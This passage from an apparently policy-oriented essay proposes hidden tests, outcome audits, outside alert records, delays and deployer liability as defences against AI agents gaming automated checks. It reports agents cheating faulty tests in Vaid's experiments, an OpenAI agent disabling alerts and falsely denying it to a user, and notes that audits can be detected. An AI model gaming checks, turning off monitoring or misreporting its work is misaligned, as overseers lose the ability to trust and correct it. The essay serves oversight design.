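The Volkswagen software could recognise the test because the test never changed. A regulator can vary the test or keep the particular questions secret until afterwards. Vaid recommends that a system accept an agent's work only after the work has passed hidden tests. Suppose a trick that fools the published check has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each of ten hidden tests. It would pass all ten about once in 1,000 times, and 10,000 random tries would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding a trick that defeats both the published check and the hidden tests.

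That calculation is optimistic, because tests written by the same people tend to share the same blind spots. It also fails if the company can submit as often as it likes and see each result, since it can then search for ways past the hidden tests too. Capping submissions helps with both problems. A limit of ten a year would bring even the original flawed check back to a 1 per cent chance of failure, but it would make an honest company wait after a silly mistake.

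A regulator can use secret tests and still respect Citron's argument about notice and comment, since people can know the rules that bind them, as they are entitled to, without seeing the tests. A driving examiner, for example, can publish everything a driver must be able to do without publishing the route. The regulator would publish the rule and the threshold but withhold the test cases until it had replaced them. It would then release the old ones so that a company that failed could dispute the result.

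Auditing outcomes goes further, because it does not depend on the test. The researchers who put equipment in Volkswagen's cars measured the pollution the law was meant to reduce. The European Union has since made road testing part of approving new car models. The household surveys in Jharkhand likewise measured the grain people received.

An auditor can usually check only a sample of decisions. If an operator games 2 per cent of its decisions and the auditor recognises every gamed one, a random sample of about 150 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the operator games only 0.1 per cent, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000. The sample must also look like ordinary business, or an agent could detect the audit and change its behaviour, as Volkswagen's software did during laboratory emissions tests.

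Outcome audits work best when an outsider can measure whether a rule has achieved its purpose, as with limits on exhaust fumes. Other outcomes are much harder to measure. No physical test can show whether a lender used bank statements to sell insurance, and the harm from a biased hiring system may show only across hundreds of applicants.

### Outside records and fast correction

OpenAI's incidents are a strong reason to keep records out of the agent's reach. If alerts go to a system that the agent has no permission to change, somebody can still notice that they have stopped when the agent turns them off at the source. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains how a customer can have safety alerts sent to a system its own team runs. This helps an honest customer supervise its agents, but a customer that wanted the agent to cheat could ignore the alerts, so a regulator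 would need a copy sent elsewhere. Even an outside record can be incomplete, because it contains only what reaches it.

Correction has to be quick to be useful. OpenAI warns in its guide that monitoring may flag an action only after the agent has completed it, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. Most coded rules do not undo past harm either. For example, NPCI's ban on collect requests between individuals returned no money to people who had already lost it.

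Vaid's experiments show how much the timing of a warning matters. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test before the system had labelled the cheat, 20 per cent of agents went on to cheat. When the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent did. A line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating only from 96 to 68 per cent. A regulator that discovers a trick should therefore block it before approving anything else, and should withdraw earlier approvals as publicly as it gave them.

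A delay gives people time to intervene. Investors in The DAO got their ether back because the fund's rules held it for several weeks, although its designers had not intended the hold as a defence against theft. The operator of a payment or benefits system could deliberately delay unusual or very large transactions and let ordinary ones through at once. The response to the RBI's proposed one-hour delay suggests that people dislike waiting. But the case for a delay gets stronger as agents get faster, since an agent can repeat a newly found trick thousands of times before a person has read the first alert.

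### Liability for whoever deploys the agent

These defences do little unless somebody stands to lose by gaming the rules. Suppose a company gains $1 million by cheating a check and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught. On average it profits unless the penalty is at least $20 million. Volkswagen's losses were large enough to frighten other carmakers, and prosecutors could show what its employees had known.

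When an agent games a check, there may be no person who knew about it. OpenAI's agent gave the false denial to a user who had asked for routine work. A law that punished only deliberate cheating would miss most cases of this kind and would reward companies for not looking too closely. The alternative is to hold whoever deploys the agent responsible for what it does to the check, whether or not anyone intended it.

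A company that deploys an AI agent has some control over how often the agent cheats, even if it rents the model. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence in the instructions raised cheating from about 6 to 44 per cent, and the choice of model could make the difference between nearly always cheating and never. The deployer also decides how many tries the agent gets, what it can edit and who receives the alerts. The usual objection to making deployers liable is that a small company cannot inspect the model it rents and should not pay for the developer's mistakes. This objection has some force, but the deployer controls these other choices and can recover the money from the developer if the fault lies in the model.

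Liability works only on parties a court can find, such as registered lenders, employers, and companies that submit their AI systems for assessment. A court cannot find the anonymous attacker who took $1,000 from a contract four days after two AI models had found the flaw. Systems open to anonymous users therefore have to rely on delays, limits on how much one transaction can move, and someone with the authority to stop payments.
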